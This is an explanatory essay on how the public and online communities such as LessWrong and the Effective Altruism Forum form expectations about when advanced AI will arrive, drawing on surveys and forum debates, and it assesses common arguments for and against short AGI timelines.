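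*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025, also found that most people know chatbots make mistakes. 74% agreed that AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and 68% disagreed with the claim that AI connected to the internet will never make things up.

In the same survey, 41.5% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33% disagreed. Respondents had already read, in a description of AI, that some systems can work without human supervision. The statement is ambiguous, so some people who agreed may have meant that programmers have to specify everything a chatbot can do, and others only that a chatbot waits for instructions. People who hold the first view have a reason to expect slow progress, but the second view has little bearing on what AI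 will be able to do in ten years.

### Feeling informed and being informed

In spring 2025, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries about AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on AI, 68% agreed that they had a good understanding of what AI is, and 53% said they knew which types of products and services use it. So at least 15% said they understood AI but did not say they knew where it is used.

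To measure overconfidence, researchers have to test the same people who rate themselves. The Ipsos and Searchlight polls covered different countries, and a person can have a reasonable idea of what AI is without knowing that a chatbot generates text word by word. The gap between the 68% in the Ipsos poll and the 28% in Searchlight's therefore doesn't show that 40% of people overrate their understanding of AI.

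*Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) cites research in which people's self-rated knowledge was unrelated, or only weakly related, to their test scores, and says the same pattern appears for AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure skill with generative AI, also describes the agreement between self-ratings and test scores as limited. It still finds self-ratings useful for measuring confidence, but warns against treating them as proof of ability, because people can underrate as well as overrate themselves.

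Self-ratings may also respond little to how much people hear about AI. The share of Ipsos respondents who claimed a good understanding rose only from 64% in 2022 to 68% in 2025. Over the same years, the share of Americans who told Pew that they had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% to 47%. (The Ipsos figures cover many countries, so this comparison is loose.)

In Eom and colleagues' survey, 40% of respondents said they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating, while 51% of Searchlight's respondents chose the right definition. Lucky guesses could easily explain the difference. If 40% knew the answer and the rest chose at random from four options, 55% would get it right.

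Swedes' self-rated knowledge had almost no relationship to when they expected machines to do all jobs, but this doesn't show whether people who actually knew more expected different dates. In Bryson Gillette's American poll, people who scored high on a quiz were more likely to expect expert-level AI, while those who rated their own knowledge highest were slightly less likely to expect it than those who claimed only a working knowledge.

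### How a picture could lead to a date

How people think AI works could affect when they expect advanced AI to arrive. Their idea of how it works would suggest what limits its abilities, and they would then estimate how quickly those limits will be overcome.

Someone who pictures a chatbot as a database will think it can give only the answers that people have stored in it. Storing more answers wouldn't let it do anything new, so this person would naturally expect AGI never to arrive, or at least not until somebody invents a completely different kind of machine. Someone who thinks programmers write the rules an AI follows may expect steady progress, but only as fast as people can write rules. AI that can do a hard job such as surgery would then seem very far off, because nobody can write down everything a surgeon knows.

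Someone who knows that the system learns patterns from text has less basis for predicting when advanced AI will arrive. More data and computing power might produce new abilities that no programmer planned, or progress might stop at whatever text can teach. People who know how the system works can therefore still disagree about dates, as specialists do. Someone who thinks a chatbot has a mind may believe that the hard part is over. If it already understands what people say to it, human-level AI could seem a year or two away, or already here.

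People's ideas about what AI is may not shape their predictions of when advanced AI will arrive. When a pollster asks for a date, they may repeat a number they have heard or choose the middle option without thinking about what AI is. They may also think chatbots are simple databases but expect companies to build something better. And people who already doubt that AGI is possible may choose the least impressive description of a chatbot because of that doubt.

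None of the surveys described so far asked the same people both how a chatbot works and when they expect AGI, so the link between those beliefs is plausible but untested. Bryson Gillette came closest, but its quiz covered what AI can do, not how it works.

Most people who picture AI as a database or a script still seem to expect advanced AI. In August 2025, 66% of Searchlight's respondents chose the database or the script. About a month later, 75% of Bryson Gillette's respondents expected people to build expert-level AI. If both polls represent American adults, the 34% who chose neither the database nor the script can account for at most 34 of those 75 percentage points. The other 41 points must come from people who chose one of the two, which means at least six in ten of them expect expert-level AI.

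This calculation counts every quiz answer as a real belief, but many were probably guesses. It also doesn't rule out an effect on the dates people predict, because those who picture AI as a database could expect expert-level AI later than everyone else.

Age differences don't help either, because they support opposite predictions. In Searchlight's data, older people tended to think that programmers wrote a chatbot's rules, which should make them expect slow progress. But older people in Cheng and colleagues' study were also more likely to describe AI in human-like terms, and that should make them expect AGI sooner.

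There is better evidence that metaphors can change opinions in general. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw crime described as a virus were more likely to favour rehabilitation than people who saw it described as a beast. In their own data, human-likeness, warmth and competence, together with the type of metaphor, explained about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. That is a correlation, though, and it concerns trust, not when people expect advanced AI to arrive. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment on how the presentation of language models affects which mental abilities people attribute to them, but it doesn't address timing either.

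### Where the ideas come from

People can name a reason for their view without knowing what caused it. Someone who mentions *The Terminator* when asked about AI may have got the idea from the film, or may have got it elsewhere and used the film as a quick way to express it. An experiment could help tell which, but most of the evidence on the sources below shows only what people mention or have come across.

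Films are the most vivid source people mention. In Pew's 2026 survey, some of the 8% who thought first of robots or science fiction named *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, says the same two films came up in earlier answers to Pew. She told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that she couldn't remember a feature film about a sinister smartphone, but that people have been "primed culturally" to fear AI.

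This is Yam's interpretation, and Pew didn't test it by comparing people who had seen the films with people who hadn't. The 8% also combines people who named a film with people who just said "robots", which could mean the ones in car factories. And when Pew asked people to describe AI's main risks in their own words, their top concerns were about losing human abilities and relationships, not the catastrophes in these films. Even if the films make people more afraid, it isn't clear whether they would make people expect advanced AI sooner or later. They make a thinking machine easy to imagine, which could make it seem closer, but *2001* also put one in a year that passed a quarter of a century ago, which could make people doubt such predictions.

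Far more people come across news coverage of AI than think first of films when they think about AI, but there is little evidence of how that coverage affects their beliefs. Pew Research Center (2025) examined the web browsing of 900 American adults, who had agreed to share it, during March 2025. That month, 93% of them visited at least one page that mentioned AI, and 49% visited a page mainly about it. The 49% includes people who visited chatbots' own websites, so the share who read a news article mainly about AI was probably lower. Browsing records also leave out television, and they can't show whether people believed what they read.

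Eom and colleagues report that attention to media, especially news about the political or ethical side of new technologies, "increased" support for AI research and its funding. A single survey can't show that media attention caused the support, because people who already favour AI may read more about it. Most Americans don't seem to think AI is overhyped. Yam told Wiblin that 21% think people make too big a deal of AI, while 36% think they make too little of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's public panel hardly changed its average rating of AI's impact over nine months, so if news from those months changed people's views on this, the changes mostly cancelled out.

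Using a chatbot doesn't seem to teach people how it works. In Searchlight's data, regular users were no more likely than respondents overall to know that a chatbot guesses the next words (27%, against 28% overall), and almost as likely to choose the database answer (44%, against 45%). If people got the database idea from using chatbots like search engines, regular users should hold it more often than others, and they don't. Frequent users did better on how chatbots learn to write, but this doesn't show that use taught them, because people who know more about technology may be more likely to use chatbots.

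The same problem affects any comparison of users' and non-users' expectations. In Pew's survey, 45% of people who don't use chatbots said a major reason was that they don't trust them to be accurate. These people's low expectations may be the cause of their not using chatbots, rather than the result. Among users, 61% said chatbots help them to be productive. In Eom and colleagues' survey, 53% of all respondents had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. The same user can easily have had both experiences, and could take the help as a sign that AGI is near or the wrong answer as a sign that it is far away.

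None of these surveys measured whether people had heard or believed statements by company heads. Some company leaders expect AGI within a few years, much as Americans did in 2023. But the public was already giving early dates in 2018, so forecasts company heads have made since then can't fully explain the public's views. In Pew's survey, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. People who distrust a company may dismiss its forecasts as advertising, or they may believe them and worry more.

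People may also take their views from those around them or from their political party. The parties have moved apart in how much they trust those who manage AI. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of Republicans who lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61%, while among Democrats it rose by 20 points to 74%. The White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that time, so people may just have been judging the new government. But the parties, which hardly differed in 2024 on whether companies would develop AI responsibly, also moved apart on that question. By 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence that companies would.

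Eom and colleagues found no similar party divide over how dangerous AI is, with 84% to 87% of Democrats, Republicans and independents considering it at least somewhat risky for society. Neither result covers when people expect advanced AI to arrive, so party loyalty could affect those expectations a great deal or not at all.

Few people admit to being influenced by what others think. Only 3% of the non-users in Pew's survey called fear of other people's judgement a major reason for avoiding chatbots, and another 11% called it a minor one. But the question was about using chatbots rather than beliefs about AI, and people often don't notice when they have picked up a view from their friends. Researchers could measure this influence by telling a random half of a sample when people like them expect AGI, then asking everyone in the sample when they expect it themselves.

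## How do online communities settle on their own timelines?

People have argued about AI timelines for years on a few internet forums, and two of these, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, also poll their members. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and, increasingly, about AI. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. There is much less evidence about Reddit's r/singularity and more sceptical technology forums. It consists of posts and the communities' own descriptions, with no count of when members expect advanced AI.

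Online forums are useful because members argue in writing and often say where their dates came from. Those dates can't show what most people expect, though, because forum members are not a sample of the public.

### What members expect

Volunteers have run a census of LessWrong readers on and off since 2009. It asks when the "singularity" will occur, which usually means the point when AI surpasses people and change becomes too fast to predict. The 2023 census also asked when AI would be able to do "intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do". In 2025, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum asked its readers both questions in *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*.

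| Poll | Singularity (median) | Expert intellectual tasks (median) |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2009 | 2067 | Not reported |
| LessWrong, 2011 | 2080 | Not reported |
| LessWrong, 2023 | 2040 | 2030 |
| LessWrong, 2024 | 2040 | Not reported |
| Effective Altruism Forum, 2025 | 2038 or 2039 | 2035 |

The median date LessWrong readers gave for the singularity moved forty years earlier between 2011 and 2023. Much of that shift could come from newcomers who expected it sooner, rather than from readers changing their minds, since fewer than a third of the 2023 respondents said they had taken a previous census.

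Predictions also varied widely around the medians. In 2024, a quarter of respondents expected the singularity by 2032 and another quarter expected it after 2060.

The question about expert tasks has a wording problem. About 7% of the LessWrong respondents who answered it in 2023 named 2023 or an earlier year, and the organiser conceded that people who thought GPT had already done it had a point. The Effective Altruism Forum's later date is also uncertain. The poll's organiser suspected that members who work on AI were more likely to vote and had shorter timelines, which would make the true median later still. The polling software also labelled one member's vote for 2029 as "70% 2026".

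All of these people chose to answer. The 2024 census had 279 respondents, and 27% of those who described how they use LessWrong had written a post that reached its front page. The organiser didn't believe the share was that high among readers in general and attributed it to the kind of person who fills in a census.

A small minority also writes most of what readers see and vote for. LessWrong gives members "karma", a score based on other people's votes on their posts and comments. Of the 207 people who reported their karma in 2024, 32 had more than 1,000 points, and the published figures imply that those 32 held at least 72% of the total. A third of respondents had never posted anything. Someone who reads LessWrong to learn what its members think is therefore mostly reading a few prolific writers, whose timelines may differ from everyone else's.

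### Who joins

The date that a forum's members typically predict for advanced AI depends partly on who joins. The description of r/singularity says its community studies the creation of superintelligence and predicts it will happen "in the near future". People who expect superintelligence in 2150, or never, have little reason to join unless they want to argue against that prediction.

LessWrong has no such statement, but its readers are an unusual group. In 2023, 56% worked or studied in computing, including 16% in AI. Readers most often found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. And 38% had read all or nearly all of the "Sequences", his long series of essays on reasoning. By 2024, about half considered themselves at least partly members of the AI alignment community,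 which works on making AI systems do what people intend.

Self-selection can't fully explain the short timelines, though. The readers of 2009 and 2011 had also sought out a site shaped by Yudkowsky, and they put the singularity in 2067 and 2080, respectively. The community seems to have been interested in the subject before its timelines became short. They probably shortened because AI improved, although changes in who visits the site could have contributed.

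Sceptical forums can attract people in a similar way. In about 2023, a user called BrickedKeyboard said they had come to awful.systems, a forum whose regulars are hostile to many views common on LessWrong, because too much certainty about the distant future seemed like a deep flaw. They also complained that LessWrong was full of "cultist" doomers who parroted a narrow range of conclusions, mainly that AGI would soon kill everyone. People put off by the mood on one forum may look for another, though we can't tell from a single post how often this happens.

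### Asking for the reasons

In December 2024, a LessWrong member asked for the strongest arguments that AGI was very close. Many people on the site seemed to expect it within five years, but the member had mostly seen three kinds of justification. Some people said they had thought about it a lot but wouldn't explain, some pointed to what staff at OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to believe, and others said it felt intuitive given recent progress. The member contrasted this with AI Impacts' survey and a poll of 138 researchers at a 2024 workshop, in which 17% expected AGI within five years and 37% expected it to take more than twenty.

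The most detailed answer came from a forecaster at the AI Futures Project. The forecaster started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and gave about even odds that AI would reach the top of the scale by the end of 2025. To make research on AI algorithms go five times as fast, such a system would still have to handle longer tasks, larger bodies of code and poorer feedback, and become cheaper or faster than people. The forecaster guessed that AI could plausibly close these gaps by the end of 2028, with AGI perhaps a year or so later, but said that this step depended on many judgement calls.

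Another member disputed that step, arguing that AI companies train their models to do well on whatever they can measure, so scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI) should rise faster than abilities nobody has learned to test. The member found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had remarkable programming skills but couldn't do the member's own job for even an hour. That model is now several generations old, but the argument applies to any forecast that treats progress on tests as a guide to progress on everything else.

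Another objection was that AGI might need new ideas, which faster engineering might not produce. The person who raised it gave the example of belief propagation, a method for calculating with linked probabilities that Judea Pearl came up with in 1982. It could have run on a 1960s computer, so a lack of computing power hadn't delayed it. Another researcher replied that someone had published it in 1962 as a way of correcting errors in transmitted data, and that he had recognised the two methods as the same in 1996. He thought this suggested how AI could speed up research just by connecting ideas that people already have.

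A different answer began with what language models lack, such as memory of particular events and the ability to keep learning. Its author thought engineers could add these fairly easily and expected "real AGI" within five years. The questioner replied that turning a prototype into something reliable often takes years, as it did with self-driving cars. After several exchanges, the two found that part of their disagreement was about definitions. The author used "AGI" to mean a system that could learn anything, while the questioner meant one that could do most jobs. The author allowed that a system that could learn anything might need up to three more years before it did substantial work.

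Some of the shorter timelines in the thread come entirely from how members defined AGI. One member said AGI had existed since at least 2022, because ChatGPT was artificial, general and an intelligence. Another predicted superintelligence between January and August 2026, reasoning that each improvement in AI would halve the time to the next. Superintelligence did not arrive in that window, but the member had given the scenario only a 20% chance, so the miss is weak evidence about how good the forecast was.

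The questioner told the author of the "real AGI" answer, "Still not convinced", and promised a full post to explain why.

### Whose opinion counts

Some members openly defend deferring to the AI companies. One answer in the thread said that if the only people building a product tell you something about it, you should believe them unless you have a very strong argument against it. But those people also profit when others believe the product will soon transform the world. They may well know more than outsiders about what their next model can do, but that doesn't mean they know more about when AGI will arrive.

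LessWrong members are less willing to defer to AI researchers in general. One member thought the huge gap between the two dates in AI Impacts' survey showed that the researchers hadn't thought about the question properly, and that giving their answers even a little weight would be irresponsible. That is a reasonable criticism of the survey. But a community that discounts researchers for thinking too little about AGI, and listens to people who chose to work on it, will hear mostly from people who expect it soon.

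Sceptics also choose which experts to rely on. In one exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member conceded that a sceptic was right to give little weight to a survey from the Forecasting Research Institute, because its design was flawed. But the member added that the sceptic should stop saying that the forum disagreed with "real experts" if nobody had run a good survey of them.

Deference is harder to avoid when forecasters keep their reasons secret. The member who wrote the answer about missing abilities had hesitated to publish the details because "convincing predictions are also blueprints for progress", and offered to share more in private messages. Another member, who had predicted AGI in about 2027 for several years, also refused to give the full reasons in public. If they are right about the danger, silence is sensible, but it prevents other members from checking the argument,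 so they have to decide whether to trust the person.

### Pressure from both sides

In April 2025, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum described the people who predict AGI soon as a subculture "saying increasingly small numbers to each other", closed to even gentle criticism. An AI researcher who also doubts that today's kind of model will lead to AGI gave a more mixed account. He had recently talked to a couple of dozen AI safety researchers at a conference. Nearly all of them were intensely interested in his doubts, and most had substantive counterarguments ready, but several newcomers had apparently never heard the idea that these models might not be enough to reach AGI.

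The critic took the newcomers as proof that the community was insular, while another member thought the account showed the opposite. Both have a point, since members can be happy to debate sceptics even if beginners rarely meet any.

Perhaps more importantly, when the researcher asked for probabilities, people almost always gave some real weight, maybe 10% or 20%, to AGI needing a completely different approach. But most of the time they thought and talked as if it wouldn't need one, and he said he did the same. A newcomer who listens to the conversation and never asks for the numbers would come away with a more confident timeline than the members hold.

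Very short timelines meet resistance too. The member who predicted AGI in about 2027 also claimed that 2026 and 2027 would bring as much progress on general AI as all of previous history. Readers downvoted the comment without replying, and the member complained. One reader then offered a bet, staking 600 "reputation points" against the member's 200 that the prediction would fail. The same reader pointed out that such bets do little to make people more careful, because those who expect AGI to be deadly don't expect to be able to collect if they win.

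In an older post, an Effective Altruism Forum member tried to sort good reasons for doubting short timelines and high risk from bad ones. The member found it boring to agree with the movement's view and painful to accept it because they wanted children, but neither feeling was evidence against it. Predicting doom also offered no reward, since anyone who did so would be embarrassed if wrong and dead if right. However, the member thought so highly of other people in the movement that, even before looking into the question, they considered the movement's view more likely to be right than a contrarian one.

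These accounts show that members feel pressure, but not how much it changes the dates they predict. Researchers could measure this by asking a random half of members to give a timeline under their own names and the other half to give one anonymously.

### The charts and scenarios everyone cites

Members who disagree about nearly everything else often cite the same few sources, such as METR's chart of time horizons. In the 2025 poll, one member extended the chart to predict that AI would soon surpass human coders, then added years for work that the chart leaves out or where AI is improving more slowly, and arrived at 2035 for AGI. The April 2025 critic had written that AI was not improving faster than Moore's law (roughly, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years). Another member cited the chart in reply, saying that time horizons were doubling about four times in two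 years. The critic answered that there was no such steady doubling on tasks that are hard for AI.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, plays a similar part. In it, AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. When the critic accused the community of swapping ever smaller numbers, a member pointed to the scenario and its long research supplements as evidence of serious work. The critic read the methods and found guesses, including one that a particular step would take people 2 to 15 years. The critic argued that putting an intuition into a mathematical model doesn't make it any more correct.

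One advantage of a detailed model is that readers can find the guess and dispute it. LessWrong members have done so at length, and one such attack on the scenario's timeline models received 372 points there.

Agreement between members is less informative than it looks because they rely on the same sources. Some of these sources are also connected, since the person who made the RE-Bench argument worked at the project behind *AI 2027*. If a hundred people shorten their timelines after reading the same scenario, their forecasts are closer to one forecast than to a hundred, and an error in the scenario would affect all of them.

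Shared evidence also loses detail as people repeat it. Most of the change in AI Impacts' median timelines came in a single jump between 2022 and 2023, but a commenter on one technology forum cited the results as a sign that nearly every median had shrunk "like clockwork every year".

### The case that there will be no AGI by 2030

The April 2025 post that set off these arguments predicted that on 1 January 2030 AGI would neither exist nor be imminent. It gave more than a dozen reasons, including that chatbots still made absurd mistakes, such as blaming a 2024 event on something that happened in 2025. It also argued that most experts and superforecasters gave much later dates, some prominent forecasters had been wrong before, financial markets didn't seem to expect AGI, and AI had hardly affected productivity.

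Much of the debate was about ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy but on which most models then scored close to zero. The author thought this showed a lack of general intelligence. Others replied that the designers had picked puzzles that current models couldn't do, so low scores just after launch were no surprise. One pointed out that going from 0.8% to 4% in about a year is very fast growth. The author compared this to eating one sandwich today and two tomorrow, arguing that a growth rate only matters if it continues.

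Later models scored much higher on ARC-AGI-2, and its designers have since released a third version. The higher scores weaken one argument for the prediction but don't refute the prediction, because the critic had said in advance that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 wouldn't prove a system was AGI.

During the debate, the critic conceded that the comparison with Moore's law was confused and dropped it. The researcher who shared the critic's doubts about current models found a larger gap in the argument, which was that some other approach might become AGI even if language models never do. He thought five years could be enough for an obscure idea to become a heavily funded technology.

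A commenter on the 2025 poll questioned whether anyone can name a median year for AGI. The commenter put the chance of AGI by 2035 at far below 1 in 10,000, but had no idea how to choose a later date. A random number generator gave 2158 and then 2083, and the commenter asked whether anyone else could show that their method was better.

### What members think would persuade an outsider

Soon after GPT-4 came out, a LessWrong member asked for the best explanation of short timelines to give a 55-year-old man with no background in machine learning. The man had liked the Sequences, and LessWrong posts had already convinced him that the risk from AI was serious. But he thought it "astronomically unlikely" that AGI was less than 80 years away.

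Other members suggested letting him talk to GPT-4, arguing that it had convinced even Bryan Caplan, an economist who had publicly bet against it. They also suggested giving him something to read, such as a blog series arguing that this could be the most important century in history, or an essay on where the arguments and the experts stood. One member preferred not to mention AI at all and recommended a study of the long-run growth of the world economy, trusting readers to work out the part about AI for themselves.

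Someone else doubted that any short explanation would work, because a sceptic would first need to learn what timelines are, then what most researchers think, and then why some people discount the researchers. Caplan was the only person anyone named as having changed his mind. He could learn from a conversation with GPT-4 what AI could already do, but not when it would be able to do the rest.

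## Which common reasons for dismissing or expecting advanced AI hold up?

People who dismiss advanced AI, or who expect it any day now, often give a one-sentence reason. Most of these reasons start from something true. For example, chatbots do make silly mistakes, and AI companies do need investors. But a true premise can still be poor evidence about when AGI will arrive, whether it is used to dismiss AGI or to expect it soon.

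### "It only predicts the next word"

Language models do start out by learning to predict text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token more likely. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 50% gets a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gets 4.6.

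Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts this account of pretraining but argues that it doesn't describe the finished model. After pretraining, developers train the model on examples of good answers to instructions, then reward it for giving the kinds of answers people prefer. Both steps change the weights set in pretraining. The finished model still writes one token at a time, but its probabilities no longer match what would come next on a typical web page.

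Developers also connect models to tools. Software can treat a model's output as a command, such as a web search, and add the result to the text the model reads next. In one comparison that Lin cites, giving GPT-4 retrieved information raised its accuracy on a set of factual questions by 33% to 49%. The model was the same in both cases, so nobody could have predicted the improvement from its training.

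Training a model to predict the next word doesn't limit its ability either, because the objective rewards correct predictions however the model makes them. Suppose a training text contains "17 × 24 =" followed by the answer. A model could memorise this answer, but there are far too many such problems to memorise, so the only way to predict all the answers well is to learn to multiply. The objective doesn't guarantee that training will find a good method, though, and developers may run out of data or computing power first. Next-word prediction is therefore compatible with AGI in five years and with no AGI at all.

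A stronger version of the argument is that a system trained on human writing can't outperform the humans who wrote it. Lin discusses a similar idea, that models produce "the average of the internet". But a model learns a range of possible continuations, including rare ones, and the bland style of many chatbots comes mostly from later training and from settings that favour likely words. Developers can also have a model generate many candidate answers and use a separate program to score them. Researchers tested a system of this kind, AlphaEvolve, on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

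This works best when a program can check the answers, as Lin acknowledges, and much of what people do at work can't be checked that way. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, quote the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that AI will learn mainly from what people do in similar situations, and won't outperform them, where nobody has good information about the right outcome. That is a good reason to expect AI to improve faster at mathematics than at management. But many definitions of AGI only require AI to match people, so even this version of the argument doesn't rule out an early date.

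Lin also rejects the idea that models just copy their training text. Most of their output recombines patterns from many sources, though they reproduce some passages word for word. Another of the six misconceptions is that chatbots learn from every conversation. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't learn on the job as a new employee would. Products partly make up for this by saving notes and documents and inserting them into later prompts. Sceptics would raise a much better question by asking whether notes can replace months of experience than by asking whether the model predicts words.

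According to Lin, people who think AGI already exists make a different mistake, which is to treat good performance on many tasks as evidence of human-like understanding. This is a fair objection to anyone who infers a mind from fluent answers. But it doesn't apply to people who define AGI by what a system can do, as most surveys and forecasters do, because a machine could perhaps do every job without understanding anything the way people do.

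### "It still makes silly mistakes"

Mistakes matter more when a system has to be more reliable. For example, METR's time horizon for the Mythos preview was at least five times as long at 50% success as at 80%. One person could see the model finish two days' work while another sees it fail at an afternoon's work, and both results would be normal for it.

Mistakes add up over a long project. An AI that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 11% of ten-step projects in which every step has to be right. At 99% per step, it will complete about 90%. A system can therefore seem unable to complete long projects, then become useful after what seems like a modest improvement.

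Mistakes matter less when they are easy to catch. If an AI succeeds half the time and makes four independent attempts, at least one will succeed 94% of the time, though the real figure would be lower because repeated attempts often fail for the same reason. An automatic test can then pick out a successful attempt. Such a test may already exist for a computer program, but somebody has to check legal advice, and that can take as long as writing it.

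People aren't always good at this checking. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. In a 2024 trial that Lin cites, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately before the AI summarized both assessments. These doctors were 82% to 85% accurate, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. So the effect of an AI's mistakes depends partly on how people work with it, which can change without a better model.

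Silly mistakes are good evidence against the claim that AGI is already here, at least if AGI has to be reliable. They are even stronger evidence when a system fails at something easy just after doing something hard, because this shows that its success at one task is a poor guide to its performance on the next. Human abilities vary too, but usually in ways employers can predict.

The mistakes AI systems make today are weaker evidence about future systems than about current ones. To estimate when advanced AI will arrive, we would need to know how quickly mistakes are becoming rarer and whether some of them come from lacking an ability that more training can't supply. It can be hard to tell which mistakes those are. Chatbots used to miscount the letters in "strawberry", partly because they receive text as tokens rather than single letters, which has little to do with general intelligence. Failures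 on unfamiliar problems could be more serious. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether those failures show a basic limit or will disappear as models grow.

### "Experts have always predicted this and been wrong"

The usual evidence for this comes from *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Armstrong and Sotala started with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if the person had given a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern.

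The joke that AI is always twenty years away therefore has only a little support. Armstrong and Sotala called the clustering among experts "weak evidence", and about two-thirds of all the predictions fell outside the range. They found even less support for the popular theory that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

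Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with everyone else was mistaken. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. The column they seem to have used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, so their data no longer support the claim that experts make the same kinds of predictions about AI as everyone else.

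Armstrong also grouped the predictors by occupation. The share of predictions that were 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% among people who worked specifically on AGI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers, and 13% among everyone else. The groups are very small, but the results suggest that predicting "about twenty years" is mainly a habit of people who have made AGI their subject.

Experts who announce a date in public may also differ from those who don't. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains the 65 predictions left after duplicates and unsuitable entries were removed from the same collection. The dates in its public statements were roughly a decade earlier than those in surveys of similar people, probably because people with exciting predictions are more eager to publish them. Donald Michie's survey of computer scientists in the 1970s suggests that most of them did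 not expect human-level AI by 2014. So experts have not always predicted that AI was close, although some of the most quotable ones have.

Failed predictions are also an unfair sample, because nearly all the predictions whose dates have passed are those that expected AI early. A 1970 prediction that human-level AI would arrive by 1990 has already failed, while a prediction of 2050 can't fail for another 24 years. The sample would therefore make experts look too optimistic even if most experts had expected a long wait.

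In more recent surveys by AI Impacts, the date by which researchers expect AI has moved earlier, and the expected wait has shrunk from about 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023 and 17 at the end of 2024. If researchers always thought AI was the same number of years away, the date would have moved one year later every year. The last two figures fall within the range where many earlier predictions clustered, which is a reason not to trust them too much.

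Recently, forecasters have more often had to admit underestimating AI progress. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Ajeya Cotra's well-known 2020 model, which compared the computing power used to train AI with estimates for the human brain, gave a median of around 2050. Training efficiency and computing power then grew faster than the model had assumed. Both can be measured, so these were real underestimates, whereas the new AGI dates show only that forecasters changed their minds.

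The best lesson from the record is that everyone should widen their range of dates for AGI in both directions, not replace "twenty years" with "never". Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts do well when they quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, but people who forecast AGI have never had that feedback. They also distinguish progress that comes from "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. Project managers can estimate grind fairly well, but mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will prove a famous conjecture. If AGI needs an insight that nobody has had, no expert can say when it will come.

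### "Companies say it to raise money"

AI companies do benefit when investors believe that AGI is coming. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) is the most developed academic version of this argument. Ordinary hype is usually short-lived because people lose interest when the technology disappoints. "Deep hype", as the paper calls it, promises to transform civilisation at some unclear point in the future. Nobody can check such a promise now, so it can attract money and attention for much longer.

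Vagueness also protects a promise from failure. A company that promises a new kind of insulin either produces it or doesn't, but one that promises general intelligence can change what it means by the term. Venture capital makes this worse, according to Belsunces Gonçalves, because its investors back companies that aren't yet profitable in the hope that a few will grow enormously, so they need stories about industries that don't exist yet. These stories can make AGI seem inevitable, regulation outdated and private companies the natural choice to control AGI.

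This explains why companies would promote AGI whether or not it was close, so it can't be used to judge how close AGI is. Similarly, a drug company has a motive to say that its drug works, but the evidence for whether it does comes from a clinical trial, not the company's accounts. In the paper's abstract, Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as lacking technical feasibility, but in the introduction calls its feasibility controversial. The second description is more accurate, and a study of what AGI's promoters say can't settle the controversy. Belsunces Gonçalves also accepts that hype sometimes leads to a breakthrough.

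Even if companies exaggerate to raise money, their hype could make AGI arrive sooner, because the money they raise pays for researchers and computing power. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

Almost anyone in this debate can accuse someone else of a hidden motive, but such accusations don't help much in predicting when advanced AI will arrive. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who suspects that some people who warn about AI are executives who would profit from regulation that keeps out their competitors. Critics of the industry also have books and talks to sell.

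It is more useful to ask whether the speaker would have said the same thing anyway. If a chief executive would predict AGI within three years however likely it was, the prediction contains no information and a listener should ignore it. But ignoring it doesn't mean concluding that AGI is far off. The listener still has other evidence, including forecasts from academics and Metaculus volunteers, who mostly have no AI model to sell, and some of those forecasts are also fairly early.

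### "The heads of the labs say so"

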